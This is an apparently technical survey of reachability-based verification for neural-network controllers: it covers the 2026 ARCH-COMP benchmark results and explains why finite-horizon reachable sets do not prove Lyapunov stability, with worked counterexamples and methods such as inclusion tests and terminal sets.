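CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, the four entrants in the 2026 competition, are all in active development. JuliaReach's developers rebuilt its Taylor-model libraries for the competition. NNV, Verisig and ReachNN took part in earlier years, and newer programs still use their main ideas. POLAR-Express is based on Taylor models propagated through both the network and the plant, and DiffReach applies a linear version of these models on graphics processors.

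## What have the tools verified, and over how long?

The broadest comparison of current tools is the ARCH-COMP competition, whose 2026 results Sasaki and colleagues published in July. The longest time horizon in those results was 40 seconds. The tools proved something narrower than stability on several tasks that sound like stability problems: keeping a cart on a spring near its rest position, holding a quadrotor's altitude, and balancing a pole on a cart.

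### How the competition works

Each team submits its tool in a container with all the necessary software preinstalled, which lets the competition server run every tool on the same hardware (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*). The 2026 server had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

The times are still only a rough guide to how fast the algorithms are. CORA is written in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, and Sasaki and colleagues caution that the programming language affects speed. Developers also choose settings separately for each benchmark. For example, JuliaReach's error tolerance for the plant ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for the spacecraft, and the reported times don't include the work of finding these values. The organisers do not rank the tools and acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

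The result of a run is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" means that the computed overapproximation satisfies the specification, and "falsified" means that the tool found a trajectory that violates it. Every other outcome is "unknown". To falsify a specification, CORA and JuliaReach compute a rigorous enclosure of the violating trajectory, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors. CROWN-Reach searches for violations by sampling.

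### The results

The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for 11 of the 12 benchmarks (✓ verified, ✗ falsified, ? unknown, – no result listed). The twelfth, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that runs in discrete time, is discussed below. TORA is the cart on a spring from the previous section. All results are for sample-and-hold control except immrax's, which are for continuous feedback.

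| Benchmark (number of state variables) | Initial set | Horizon (control periods) | Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | lead car at 90 to 110, follower at 10 to 11 | 5 s (50) | keep a safe gap | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.12 | ✓ 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU controller (4) | 0.1 wide in each variable | 20 s (20) | all variables within ±2 | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 66 |
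| TORA, tanh controller (4) | 0.02 to 0.03 wide | 5 s (10) | reach a target box | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.12 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller (4) | same | 5 s (10) | same | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.15 |
| Unicycle (4) | 0.01 to 0.05 wide | 10 s (50) | reach a goal box | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
| Single pendulum (2) | angle 1 to 1.175, angular velocity 0 to 0.2 | 1 s (20) | angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s on | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.65 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
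| Double pendulum, "less robust" (4) | 1 to 1.3 in each variable | 1 s (20) | all variables between −1.7 and 2 | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67 | – | ✓ 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" (4) | same | 0.4 s (20) | all variables within ±1.5 | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.39 |
| Airplane (12) | three velocities and three angles 0 to 1, the rest 0 | 2 s (20) | sideways position and angles within ±1 | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
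| Attitude control (6) | 0.01 wide in each variable | 3 s (30) | avoid an unsafe box | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | unclear | ✓ 7.2 |
| Quadrotor (12) | positions and velocities within ±0.4, the rest 0 | 5 s (50) | altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | – | ? (✓ 9.5 from a smaller set) |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | positions 70 to 106, velocities within ±0.28 | 40 s (40) | obey a speed limit that depends on distance | ? 95 | – | – | ? (✓ 7.5 from a smaller set) |
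| Navigation, standard controller (4) | positions 2.9 to 3.1, the rest 0 | 6 s (30) | avoid an obstacle, be in the goal at 6 s | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust controller (4) | same | 6 s (30) | same | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 33 | ✓ 7.6 |
| Cart-pole (4) | within ±0.05 or ±0.1 | 10 s (500) | position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s on | ✓ 227, from a smaller set | ? 6.5 | – | – |

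At least one tool verified 11 of these 15 properties from the full initial set. Two others are false, and the docking and cart-pole properties remain open.

The immrax entry for attitude control is "unclear" because the report's table marks the property as falsified, while the accompanying text says that immrax verified the benchmark. The discrepancy may come from the benchmark description, which states that the aim is to show that the specification does not hold.

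The horizon in seconds is a poor measure of difficulty. Every benchmark in the table except the cart-pole lasts between 10 and 50 control periods, whether that takes 0.4 seconds or 40. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so its 10-second horizon spans 500 periods. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on that benchmark because of this high frequency.

The two double-pendulum controllers have different specifications, so the labels "more robust" and "less robust" don't help much in judging which is better. With the "more robust" controller, the pendulum's state has to stay in a tighter box. Starting from the top corner of the initial set, where all four variables equal 1.3, it leaves that box within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds.

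### What "verified" covers

A safety property must hold over the entire reach tube. The script in JuliaReach's *Attitude Control* puts boxes around the tube for all 3 seconds and checks that none of them touches the unsafe box.

A goal property requires much less. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it as requiring every trajectory to be in the goal at some time up to the horizon, though different trajectories may get there at different times. Reachability tools usually test whether the whole computed set lies inside the goal at one particular time, which is a stricter condition but easier to check. In the unicycle benchmark, a small vehicle has to arrive near the origin at low speed. JuliaReach checks the set at exactly 10 seconds, because simulated trajectories reach the goal only at the last moment. The result therefore doesn't cover where the vehicle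 is at 11 seconds.

In TORA's goal task, all four tools proved that the cart reaches the target box, but it cannot stay there. The box covers positions from −0.1 to 0.2 and velocities from −0.9 to −0.6. Any cart inside it is moving at 0.6 or faster through a space 0.3 wide, so it must leave within half a second.

Some verdicts also depend on simplifications of the benchmark. The unicycle has a small disturbance that can vary over time, but JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant.

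The collision-avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, involves a bigger simplification. Nine networks advise a pilot once a second for 10 seconds, and for most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay clear of the other one whatever the pilot chooses. The tools instead checked fixed rules in which the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Of four initial climb rates, −19.5 passes under both rules, −22.5 passes only under the first, and −25.5 and −28.5 fail under both. A failure under either rule disproves the specification, so it is false for the last three rates. Passing under both rules does not prove it for −19.5, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together now may lead to a more helpful advisory a second later.

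### Tasks that sound like stability

TORA's ReLU controller is supposed to bring the cart to rest, but the tools verified only that all four variables stay within ±2 for 20 seconds, about three swings of the spring. The cart starts with a swing of at most about 1, so its position and velocity would stay within these limits even if it kept swinging just as widely for the full 20 seconds. Verifying even this was difficult for JuliaReach, which had to split the initial set into 240 boxes, while CROWN-Reach needed 12.

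The quadrotor task is closer to stabilisation. Over 5 seconds, the quadrotor starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4, has to climb into the band from 0.94 to 1.06, and should then stay there. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds.

JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor task only with the starting positions and velocities cut from ±0.4 to ±0.004. With six uncertain variables, that is one trillionth of the original volume. The benchmark requires the quadrotor to "remain" in the band but gives no time by which it must have entered. The JuliaReach script tests only the last computed set, which ends at 5 seconds, so a trajectory that entered the band, left it and came back in time would pass. All three tools list the task as "reach".

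The cart-pole specification is the strictest of these. For every trajectory from the initial set, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds, which is 100 control periods. Position and angle can start as far as 0.1 from zero. CORA proved this only after each variable's initial range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's result was "unknown" for what appears to be the same task, listed as "Balancing".

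No tool verified spacecraft docking in full. In this problem, one spacecraft approaches another, and for 40 seconds its speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2·n·d, where d is the distance between them and n = 0.001027. CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew rapidly over time and the verdict was unknown. JuliaReach's simulations also suggested that the controller is correct. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* contains a proof for initial velocities within ±0.14, half the original range.

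Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. That explanation fits JuliaReach better than CORA, since a set that grows uncontrollably would fail a linear limit too. The initial set also leaves very little room for error. In its nearest corner, the spacecraft can be moving at 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a computed set less than 2% too large is enough to spoil the proof. Halving the velocities lowers the top starting speed to 0.198, about half the limit.

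### The same pendulum passes and fails

The single pendulum starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax found that it is false under continuous feedback, because a trajectory that starts with the largest allowed angle and angular velocity is still above 1 radian at 0.5 seconds. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had noted this disagreement the year before and traced it to the two models of feedback.

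Both verdicts are correct, but for different closed loops. In the sampled loop, the torque on the pendulum is up to 0.05 seconds out of date, and this delay changes the verdict. As the control period shrinks, the sampled trajectories approach the continuous ones, one of which misses the deadline. A fast enough version of the same controller would therefore fail the specification that the slower one meets. immrax's very short times on cruise control and TORA are also for different problems from those the other tools solved.

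Akinwande and colleagues reran most of the 2025 benchmarks in discrete time. They replaced each differential equation ẋ = f with the forward Euler rule,

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f·Δt,

which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. In this model the single pendulum fails again, and so do both of TORA's goal tasks. Euler steps distort an undamped spring considerably. With steps of half a second, each one enlarges the swing by a factor of √1.25, or about 12%, so the simulated cart gains energy that the real one would not have.

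The change of model also affected which problems the tools could solve. None of the six tools in the comparison verified the quadrotor or the docking task in discrete time, although CORA had verified the continuous-time quadrotor in about half a minute. The six included CLIPPER, a new program by Akinwande and colleagues that splits computed sets at intermediate times as well as at the start. It verified six of the eight properties that hold in the discrete-time model, and CORA verified five.

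### What has changed since 2025

On the same benchmarks and server, the four tools that returned in 2026 verified and falsified essentially the same properties as in 2025. NNV, the fifth entrant in 2025, did not take part in 2026, but this removed nothing from the list of verified properties because other tools had also proved every property that NNV had.

The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed, thanks to its rebuilt libraries. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for TORA's 20-second task and from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum. But Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that it took longer on the robust navigation controller, 7.6 seconds in 2026 against 5.2 in 2025. On the same 12 benchmarks as in 2024, they counted only one more verified instance, by CORA.

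The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can handle larger networks when there is no plant, and they call for harder benchmarks with larger controllers. However, size does not explain the present failures. Three tools verified the unicycle's controller, which has 500 hidden neurons, in about 10 seconds or less, while the docking task, whose controller has 512, is still unsolved.

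## Why does a verified reachable set not prove stability?

TORA's ReLU controller is supposed to bring the cart to rest. Three tools verified that the cart's variables stay within ±2 for 20 seconds, but this doesn't prove stability, because a loop with an unstable equilibrium can also stay within those bounds for that long.

In their related work section, Lechner and colleagues briefly explain why they set aside the reachability tools Sherlock, ReachNN, NNV, LRT-NG, Verisig and GoTube. They grant that reachability and stability are related, because a system must reach a set before it can settle there. But they object that the tools consider "some" trajectories rather than "all", as the first section described, and that they assume a finite horizon and a deterministic system. They conclude that the tools do not apply to stability in stochastic systems, the subject of their paper.

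For a deterministic loop, the finite horizon is the serious obstacle. The contrast between "some" and "all" turns out not to matter, but the passage leaves out two other gaps: the tools start from a chosen initial set, and Lyapunov stability makes demands at arbitrarily small distances from the equilibrium. Random systems have a later section to themselves. (Bounded disturbances are not a problem, and the method of Dutta and colleagues allows for them.)

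### "Some" and "all"

The word "some" comes from the definition of the reachable set. But every x₀ in X₀ contributes its own state φ(T, x₀) to R(T). If R(T) lies inside a goal region G, all of these states do too, and the converse also holds, so

R(T) ⊆ G exactly when φ(T, x₀) ∈ G for all x₀ ∈ X₀.

The reachable set contains every state that some trajectory can reach, so if the whole set lies inside G, all trajectories are in G at the times the set covers. The same conclusion follows if an overapproximation of the set lies inside G.

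Dutta and colleagues ask whether any trajectory from X₀ reaches a target set within the horizon. In a safety problem, the target is the unsafe set, and the desired answer is that no trajectory reaches it. To prove that the loop reaches a desirable target, they instead check that the whole reachable set lies inside the target at some instant.

Similarly, Lechner and colleagues assume that no trajectory can leave the set in which the system should settle. They remark that proving stability then reduces to proving that the system reaches this set with probability one from every starting state. This is also a reachability problem, but with no time limit.

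### Outer and inner sets

An overapproximation cannot prove that some trajectory reaches a given state, even though the definition of the reachable set refers to "some" trajectory. In the first section's cart example, the enclosure [2, 5] of the true set [3, 4] contains both 3.5, where the cart can be, and 4.5, where it cannot, with no way to tell them apart. Proving that the cart can be at 3.5 requires either a concrete trajectory, such as the one that starts at 0.5, or an inner approximation, which is a set guaranteed to lie within the true one, such as [3.2, 3.8].

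The same distinction matters when a tool works backwards from a target to the states that lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes outer approximations of the "may" set, the states that can reach the target, and inner approximations of the "must" set, the states that are certain to reach it. The loop avoids the target if no initial state lies in the outer set, and reaches it if every initial state lies in the inner set. The computation doesn't determine whether the loop reaches the target from states that are in the outer set but not the inner one.

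A growing enclosure therefore does not prove instability. The running example with k = 1.5 is stable, even though the crudest calculation gave a rapidly growing set. Disproving stability requires finding actual trajectories that move away.

### An unstable loop that passes

Now lower the gain in the running example to k = 0.99. The controller is slightly too weak to cancel the plant's own growth, and under continuous feedback the loop becomes

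ẋ = 0.01x, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(0.01t).

Suppose the initial set is [−0.1, 0.1] and the specification is the one TORA had to meet, which is to stay within ±2 for 20 seconds. The true reachable set after 20 seconds is [−0.1e^0.2, 0.1e^0.2], or about [−0.122, 0.122]. A tool that splits the initial set at zero can compute this without approximating the network. It correctly returns "verified", since the limit is about 16 times as large as the set.

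The trajectories from the two endpoints leave the box after about 300 seconds (100 ln 20) and then go off to infinity. Every other trajectory eventually does the same, except the one that starts at exactly zero. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 takes longer to leave the box, about 760 seconds. The equilibrium is therefore unstable.

With k = 1.01 the equation is ẋ = −0.01x, and every trajectory converges to zero. After 20 seconds the reachable set is about [−0.082, 0.082]. The enclosure [−0.13, 0.13] contains the reachable sets of both this loop and the unstable one at every time up to 20 seconds, so the enclosure alone cannot establish which loop it came from. A tighter enclosure would distinguish these two gains. But with k = 0.9999 and k = 1.0001 the radii after 20 seconds are 0.1002 and 0.0998, and a tool would need an error below 0.2% to determine whether the set had grown or shrunk.

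### Why a longer horizon does not settle the matter

Extending the analysis a little past 300 seconds would expose the loop with k = 0.99. It would not expose k = 0.999999, whose trajectories from ±0.1 need about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, to leave the box. In general, if k = 1 − η for a small positive η, they leave after

ln(20)/η seconds.

For every horizon T, any η below ln(20)/T gives an unstable loop that stays inside the box until after T, so no single horizon is long enough to reveal instability in every loop.

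The situation is slightly better for a single given loop. If some trajectory leaves the box, it does so at a finite time, so an engineer who keeps extending a sufficiently accurate analysis will eventually detect it. But however far the analysis extends, finding no violation so far doesn't rule out a later one.

There is also a more basic obstacle. What the loop does after time T can depend on the controller's outputs at states that the analysis never covered. To see this, give the network with k = 0.99 two more neurons, so that

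u = −0.99(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) − (ReLU(x − 0.15) − ReLU(−x − 0.15)).

The new neurons output zero as long as x is between −0.15 and 0.15. From the initial set [−0.1, 0.1], the old and new loops therefore have identical reachable sets for the first 40 seconds and different ones afterwards. Above 0.15 the new loop follows ẋ = 0.15 − 0.99x, so its positive trajectories settle at about 0.1515 and its negative ones at about −0.1515, while the old loop's trajectories grow without limit. Even an exact analysis that stops at 20 seconds returns the same answer for both loops. A finite-time reachable set leaves later behavior open in this way unless trajectories never leave the computed tube, in which case the tube already covers all their future states. A finite computation can sometimes detect this, as the next section explains.

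For some classes of system, no algorithm can decide stability in every case. The talk *Reasoning about Stability* (Viswanathan, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2014) discusses systems whose state moves at a constant velocity within each of several regions and changes velocity at the borders. In five dimensions, stability is undecidable for these systems, and the proof translates reachability questions into stability questions. But the talk also shows that stability is not always the harder problem. An algorithm decides stability for certain switched systems in the plane, while at the time nobody knew whether reachability was decidable for a closely related class. The algorithm only needs to consider the area near the origin, where the regions look like wedges.

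### Starts outside the initial set

A forward reachable set covers only the chosen initial set. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says that forward sets are therefore mainly useful for checking a particular worst-case initial set. Backward sets show more generally which initial states are safe.

Dutta and colleagues' experiment with TORA shows how small the chosen set can be. Their stated aim is to stabilise the system at the state where all four variables are zero. The initial box is 0.01 wide in each variable, with the cart's position between 0.60 and 0.61 and its velocity between −0.70 and −0.69, so it does not contain the equilibrium. The computed tube covers 20 control periods from those starts, but it gives no information about a cart that starts almost at rest near the target, which is the case that Lyapunov stability concerns.

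Trajectories that start further from zero can also behave quite differently. Suppose that the actuator in the running example can deliver only inputs between −1 and 1, and take k = 1.5. Trajectories from [−0.1, 0.1] converge as before. But once x exceeds 2/3, the input saturates at −1 and the loop follows ẋ = x − 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 still returns to zero, but one that starts at 1.1 moves away, passes 2 after 2.3 seconds and never comes back. The region of attraction is (−1, 1), and a reachable set computed from [−0.1, 0.1] does not show where that region ends, however long the horizon.

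Lechner and colleagues' definition of stability requires convergence from every state in the system's state space, which they assume to be closed and bounded. A reachability tool could in principle take that whole space as its initial set, but the overapproximation error would then be largest, since all the methods described earlier lose accuracy on wide sets.

### Starts close to the equilibrium

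Lyapunov stability requires a margin δ for every tolerance ε, but one run of a reachability tool tests only one pair. In the example with k = 0.99, the run tested δ = 0.1 and ε = 2 up to 20 seconds.

Even a reachable set verified for all time would not prove stability. In the loop with the two extra neurons, every trajectory that starts within 0.1 of zero stays within 0.152 of it forever. Proving that bound would be useful, but the equilibrium at zero is still unstable. For a tolerance of 0.05, no margin works, because every trajectory that starts away from zero eventually moves further from it than that. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 does so after about 390 seconds.

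For a linear loop, one pair of tolerance ε and starting margin δ is enough if it holds for all time. Halving the initial state halves the entire trajectory, so the same ratio of δ to ε works at every scale. A nonlinear loop can behave differently at each scale, in which case no finite list of pairs covers every ε.

Numerical error also makes convergence harder to prove close to the equilibrium. Suppose a tool tracks the stable loop ẋ = −0.5x but adds a fixed error of 0.0001 to the radius every second. The computed radius obeys ṙ = −0.5r + 0.0001, so it settles at 0.0002 instead of zero. This computation could show that trajectories come within 0.0002 of the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it.

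Methods designed for stability face the same difficulty. Lechner and colleagues point out that several earlier methods either assume that a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium is already known to be stable or check their conditions only outside it. Their own method avoids the problem by targeting a set with some width instead of a single point. Their definition requires that no trajectory leaves the set and that all trajectories converge to it with probability one. It omits the ε-δ condition for starts just outside the set, so a trajectory that starts there can make a large detour before converging.

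### Abstractions that lose stability

Computer scientists often verify a property of a complicated system by proving it for a simpler one, called an abstraction. This is sound if the abstraction preserves the property. The strictest of the usual criteria is bisimulation, a relation that pairs states of one system with states of the other. Whenever either system moves from a paired state, the other can move so that the two new states are also paired. Bisimulation preserves safety and the other properties that verification tools normally check.

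It does not preserve stability. Pieter Cuijpers proved this for equilibria of hybrid systems, and Viswanathan and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and it evolves by

φ(t, x₀) = x₀^(1/2^t).

After one second the state is the square root of x₀, after two seconds the fourth root, and so on. The states 0 and 1 are equilibria, and every state in between rises towards 1. The equilibrium at 1 is asymptotically stable, since each trajectory that starts near it keeps getting closer. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable. For example, a trajectory that starts at 0.000001 reaches 0.001 after one second, 0.03 after two and 0.65 after five.

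The relation containing every pair of states in [0, 1] is a bisimulation of the system with itself, because if p moves to p′ and q moves to q′, then (p′, q′) is also in the relation. The relation includes the pair (0, 1). Since 1 is stable and 0 is not, bisimulation does not preserve stability.

The relation corresponds to an abstraction that shrinks the whole interval to one abstract state. This abstraction is enough to prove that the system never leaves [0, 1], but it discards the distances between states. To carry stability from one system to another, a relation must pair states near the first equilibrium only with states near the second.

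The standard temporal logics, used to write specifications such as "always safe" or "eventually in the goal", cannot distinguish bisimilar states. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore conclude that these logics cannot express stability. Adding operators for the interior and closure of a set does not help, and in 2014 they called finding the right logic an open question.

Cuijpers made bisimulation preserve the stability of equilibria by requiring the relation to be continuous. *Pre-orders for Reasoning about Stability* (2012), by Prabhakar, Dullerud and Viswanathan, proved that this is still too weak for the stability of a moving trajectory, which requires neighbouring trajectories to stay close to it. For example, in ẋ = 1 all trajectories move at the same speed, so two that start 0.01 apart stay 0.01 apart. Relating each x to y = eˣ gives the system ẏ = y, where the distance between two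 trajectories grows like eᵗ. The relation is continuous in both directions and matches the motions exactly, but it stretches distances more and more as x increases. Up to any fixed time T the stretching is bounded, so an analysis over a finite horizon would not reveal the difference.

The 2012 paper therefore requires uniform continuity, meaning that one margin must work across the whole state space. The journal article that followed, *Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (2015), recasts many classical stability proofs in these terms, with each proof constructing a simple, obviously stable system that stands in for the complicated one. A Lyapunov function does this by reducing the whole state to a single number that never rises. *Pre-orders for reasoning about stability properties with respect to input* (2013) gives counterexamples showing that uniform continuity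 is again necessary when stability is defined with respect to changes in the input.

### The same graph for a stable and an unstable system

Tools that verify safety often abstract a system as a finite graph. *An Algorithmic Approach to Stability Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Prabhakar and García Soto, 2015) compares two systems in the plane that switch between the linear equations ẋ = Ax and ẋ = Bx. The first system follows B in the upper right and lower left quadrants and A in the other two. The second does the opposite. Both circle the origin clockwise, but the first spirals inwards and the second outwards.

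The graph's nodes are the four half-axes, and an arrow joins one half-axis to the next wherever a trajectory can cross the quadrant between them. Both systems give the same graph, a cycle of four arrows. The graph correctly overapproximates where trajectories can go, but it doesn't show which system is stable.

Prabhakar and García Soto add one number to each arrow, an upper bound on how much a trajectory's distance from the origin changes during the crossing. In the first system, a trajectory that leaves the positive y axis at distance d arrives at the positive x axis at a distance of at most 0.52d. The next crossing has the bound 0.34, and then the two numbers repeat. A full turn therefore multiplies the distance by at most

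0.52 × 0.34 × 0.52 × 0.34 ≈ 0.03.

In the second system the bounds are 3.2 and 2.1, and the product is about 45. Because these are upper bounds, a product above 1 means only that trajectories may diverge, but in this system a sample trajectory does diverge.

If the product of the bounds is below 1 on every cycle, and trajectories that stay in one region forever also converge, the system is asymptotically stable. The bounds are ratios, so they apply at every distance from the origin, and they hold for every future pass around a cycle. The proof therefore covers the infinite time horizon and the small distances that an ordinary reachable set misses.

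### Stability studied through reachability

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), whose method is covered in a later section, seems to contradict Lechner and colleagues. It calls the stability of loops with neural controllers a well-studied problem, "particularly through the lens of reachability analysis".

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as reachability analysis. Reachable Polyhedral Marching, one of the three works that Yarbrough and colleagues cite for the claim, divides a ReLU network into the regions where it is linear and uses them to compute invariant sets, and invariance already covers all future time. The tools that Lechner and colleagues list compute reachable sets only up to a deadline, so the objection about the horizon applies to them.

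Stability proofs that use the weighted graphs also rely on reachability, because each weight comes from computing which states on one half-axis lead to which states on the next. Prabhakar and García Soto found that the usual tools could not do this for linear dynamics when a trajectory may spend unlimited time in a region, because the computed set keeps changing and the calculation never finishes. They were therefore working on methods that bound the change in distance directly, without first bounding the set for a finite time.

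Yarbrough and colleagues do not use reachability analysis for the part of their proof that shows their Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. V is a ReLU network, and they note that reachability methods are good at showing that a network's output is positive throughout a region, but they write that current reachability analysis does not support this condition. The range of V over any region that includes the equilibrium contains zero, and a bound on that range cannot show that V is zero only at the equilibrium.

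## When can a finite computation settle all future time?

Suppose that at some time T, every trajectory from the initial set is back inside it. The analysis up to T then also covers what happens afterwards, because each trajectory continues as one that starts in the initial set. One extra comparison at the end of the run, between the reachable set at T and the initial set, can therefore extend a finite reachability result to all future time.

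### The inclusion argument

Let a tool follow a sampled loop for K control periods, up to T = KΔ, and suppose that the last set it computes lies inside the initial set:

R̂(T) ⊆ X₀.

Then every trajectory from X₀ stays in the computed reach tube for ever. To prove this, take any x₀ in X₀. Its state at time T belongs to R̂(T) and hence to X₀. At that instant the controller takes a new reading. The loop is also time-invariant, which means that neither the plant's equation nor the network depends on the clock. The trajectory therefore continues exactly as if it had started from its present state at time zero:

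φ(T + s, x₀) = φ(s, φ(T, x₀)).

For s between 0 and T, the right-hand side is a state on a trajectory that starts in X₀, so the tube contains it. At time 2T the trajectory is in X₀ again, so the same step covers the next T seconds, and repeating it covers all later times. The argument also holds with bounded disturbances if the same bounds apply at all times.

Under continuous feedback T can be any time, but with a sampled controller it has to be a sampling instant. The first section's loop is an example, with ẋ = u, u = −x and a control period of 3 seconds. One second after the first reading, the state is (1 − 1)x₀ = 0 for every x₀, so the reachable set has shrunk from [−1, 1] to a single point. But the input stays at −x₀ until the next reading, when the state is −2x₀. The loop diverges even though R(1) lies well inside X₀.

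Passing the test does not make X₀ itself invariant, because trajectories can leave X₀ and come back. In the frictionless oscillator, a square centered on the origin returns to its starting position after a full turn, so R(2π) = X₀, but its corners leave the original square along the way. The trajectories stay inside the tube, which is a disc. Each also stays at a constant distance from the origin, so inclusion alone does not imply convergence. In discrete time there are no states between steps, so a set that maps into itself in one step is invariant.

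The test can succeed only if the trajectories end up inside the initial set. TORA's initial box excludes the rest position, so no tool can pass the test from that box if the controller brings the cart to rest. CORA's cart-pole proof is more promising. If its reduced initial set is still centred on zero, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity can start at least 20 times further from zero than the 0.001 allowed at the end. If the cart's velocity, which the specification omits, also ends inside its initial range, the trajectories stay in CORA's tube for ever, and the other three variables are within 0.001 of zero during the last two seconds of every ten-second period.

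### An invariant interval around the wrong target

Take the plant of the running example, ẋ = x + u, with a different network:

u = −2(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)).

Between −1 and 1 both neurons output zero and the controller does nothing. Further out it pushes the state back. Under continuous feedback the loop is

- ẋ = x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- ẋ = 2 − x for x > 1,
- ẋ = −2 − x for x < −1.

A trajectory that starts at 3 follows x(t) = 2 + e⁻ᵗ and reaches about 2.37 after 1 second. Trajectories on a line cannot pass one another, so the interval [−3, 3] maps into about [−2.37, 2.37] and passes the inclusion test. After t seconds the interval is [−2 − e⁻ᵗ, 2 + e⁻ᵗ], so every trajectory converges to [−2, 2].

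If the controller is supposed to hold the state at 0, it fails. Zero is an unstable equilibrium, so nearby trajectories move away from it. One that starts at 0.001 passes 1 after 6.9 seconds and settles at 2. All trajectories with positive starting points converge to 2 and all those with negative ones to −2, so only the trajectory that starts at 0 stays there. The computation has proved only that trajectories converge to a set containing 0.

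The loop maps [−2, 2] onto itself, so even the exact reachable sets stop shrinking there, and a longer or more accurate computation would not help. The sets show where the trajectories are as a group but not where each one goes. If the specification only requires the state to stay within ±3, the sets are enough to prove that it holds for all time.

A tool can also fail to verify the inclusion because its enclosure is too loose. Suppose it bounds each neuron between two parallel lines over the whole interval [−r, r], as in the second section. The computed radius then grows at the rate 2 − 1/r, which is positive for every r ≥ 1, so the interval never appears to shrink. Splitting the initial interval at −1 and 1 fixes this. Both neurons are linear on the outer pieces, so the calculation there is exact. The middle piece ends with a computed radius of 2.35 (the true one is 1.63), and the union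 of the three pieces is again [−2.37, 2.37].

### Handing over to a local proof

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, study the target-avoid problem, which is to prove that the loop is in a target set at time T and avoids an unsafe set until then. They remark that combining several such problems can establish invariance and stability. The inclusion argument needs only one, with X₀ as both the initial set and the target set. Stability is harder because a finite chain of these problems always ends in a set of nonzero width, so a separate proof must show that the state converges from that set to the equilibrium.

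Let Ω be a terminal set, meaning a set from which every trajectory has already been proved to converge to the equilibrium. If R̂(T) ⊆ Ω at a sampling instant T, every trajectory from X₀ also converges. If the proof for Ω also establishes Lyapunov stability, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and its region of attraction includes X₀. The reachability tool needs to be accurate only until its computed set fits inside Ω, because the proof for Ω covers all later times and arbitrarily small distances from the equilibrium.

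For example, the previous section's loop with a saturating actuator follows ẋ = −0.5x for |x| ≤ 2/3, so [−2/3, 2/3] can serve as Ω. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 follows x(t) = 1 − 0.1eᵗ until it enters Ω after 1.2 seconds. A reachability run of 1.25 seconds from [−0.9, 0.9] therefore extends the proof of convergence to that interval. A trajectory that starts at ±0.99 takes 3.5 seconds to enter Ω. The edge of the region of attraction is at ±1, and each tenfold reduction in the starting point's distance from it adds another 2.3 seconds, so no finite run covers the whole region.

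Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, give such a proof for linear plants in discrete time, x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). A ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant wherever the same neurons are active, so in the region around the equilibrium it computes u = Wx + b with a fixed matrix W and vector b. Karg and Lucia require b = 0 and all eigenvalues of A + BW to have magnitude below 1, which makes the linear loop asymptotically stable. They take Ω to be an invariant set inside this region and use mixed-integer linear programming to check that the reachable set after some number of steps lies in Ω.

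The equilibrium has to be in the interior of the linear region. In the running example, both neurons have their kink at zero, so the equilibrium lies on the border between two regions. The same formula happens to hold on both sides in this example, but in general each side has its own matrix, and checking only one is not enough.

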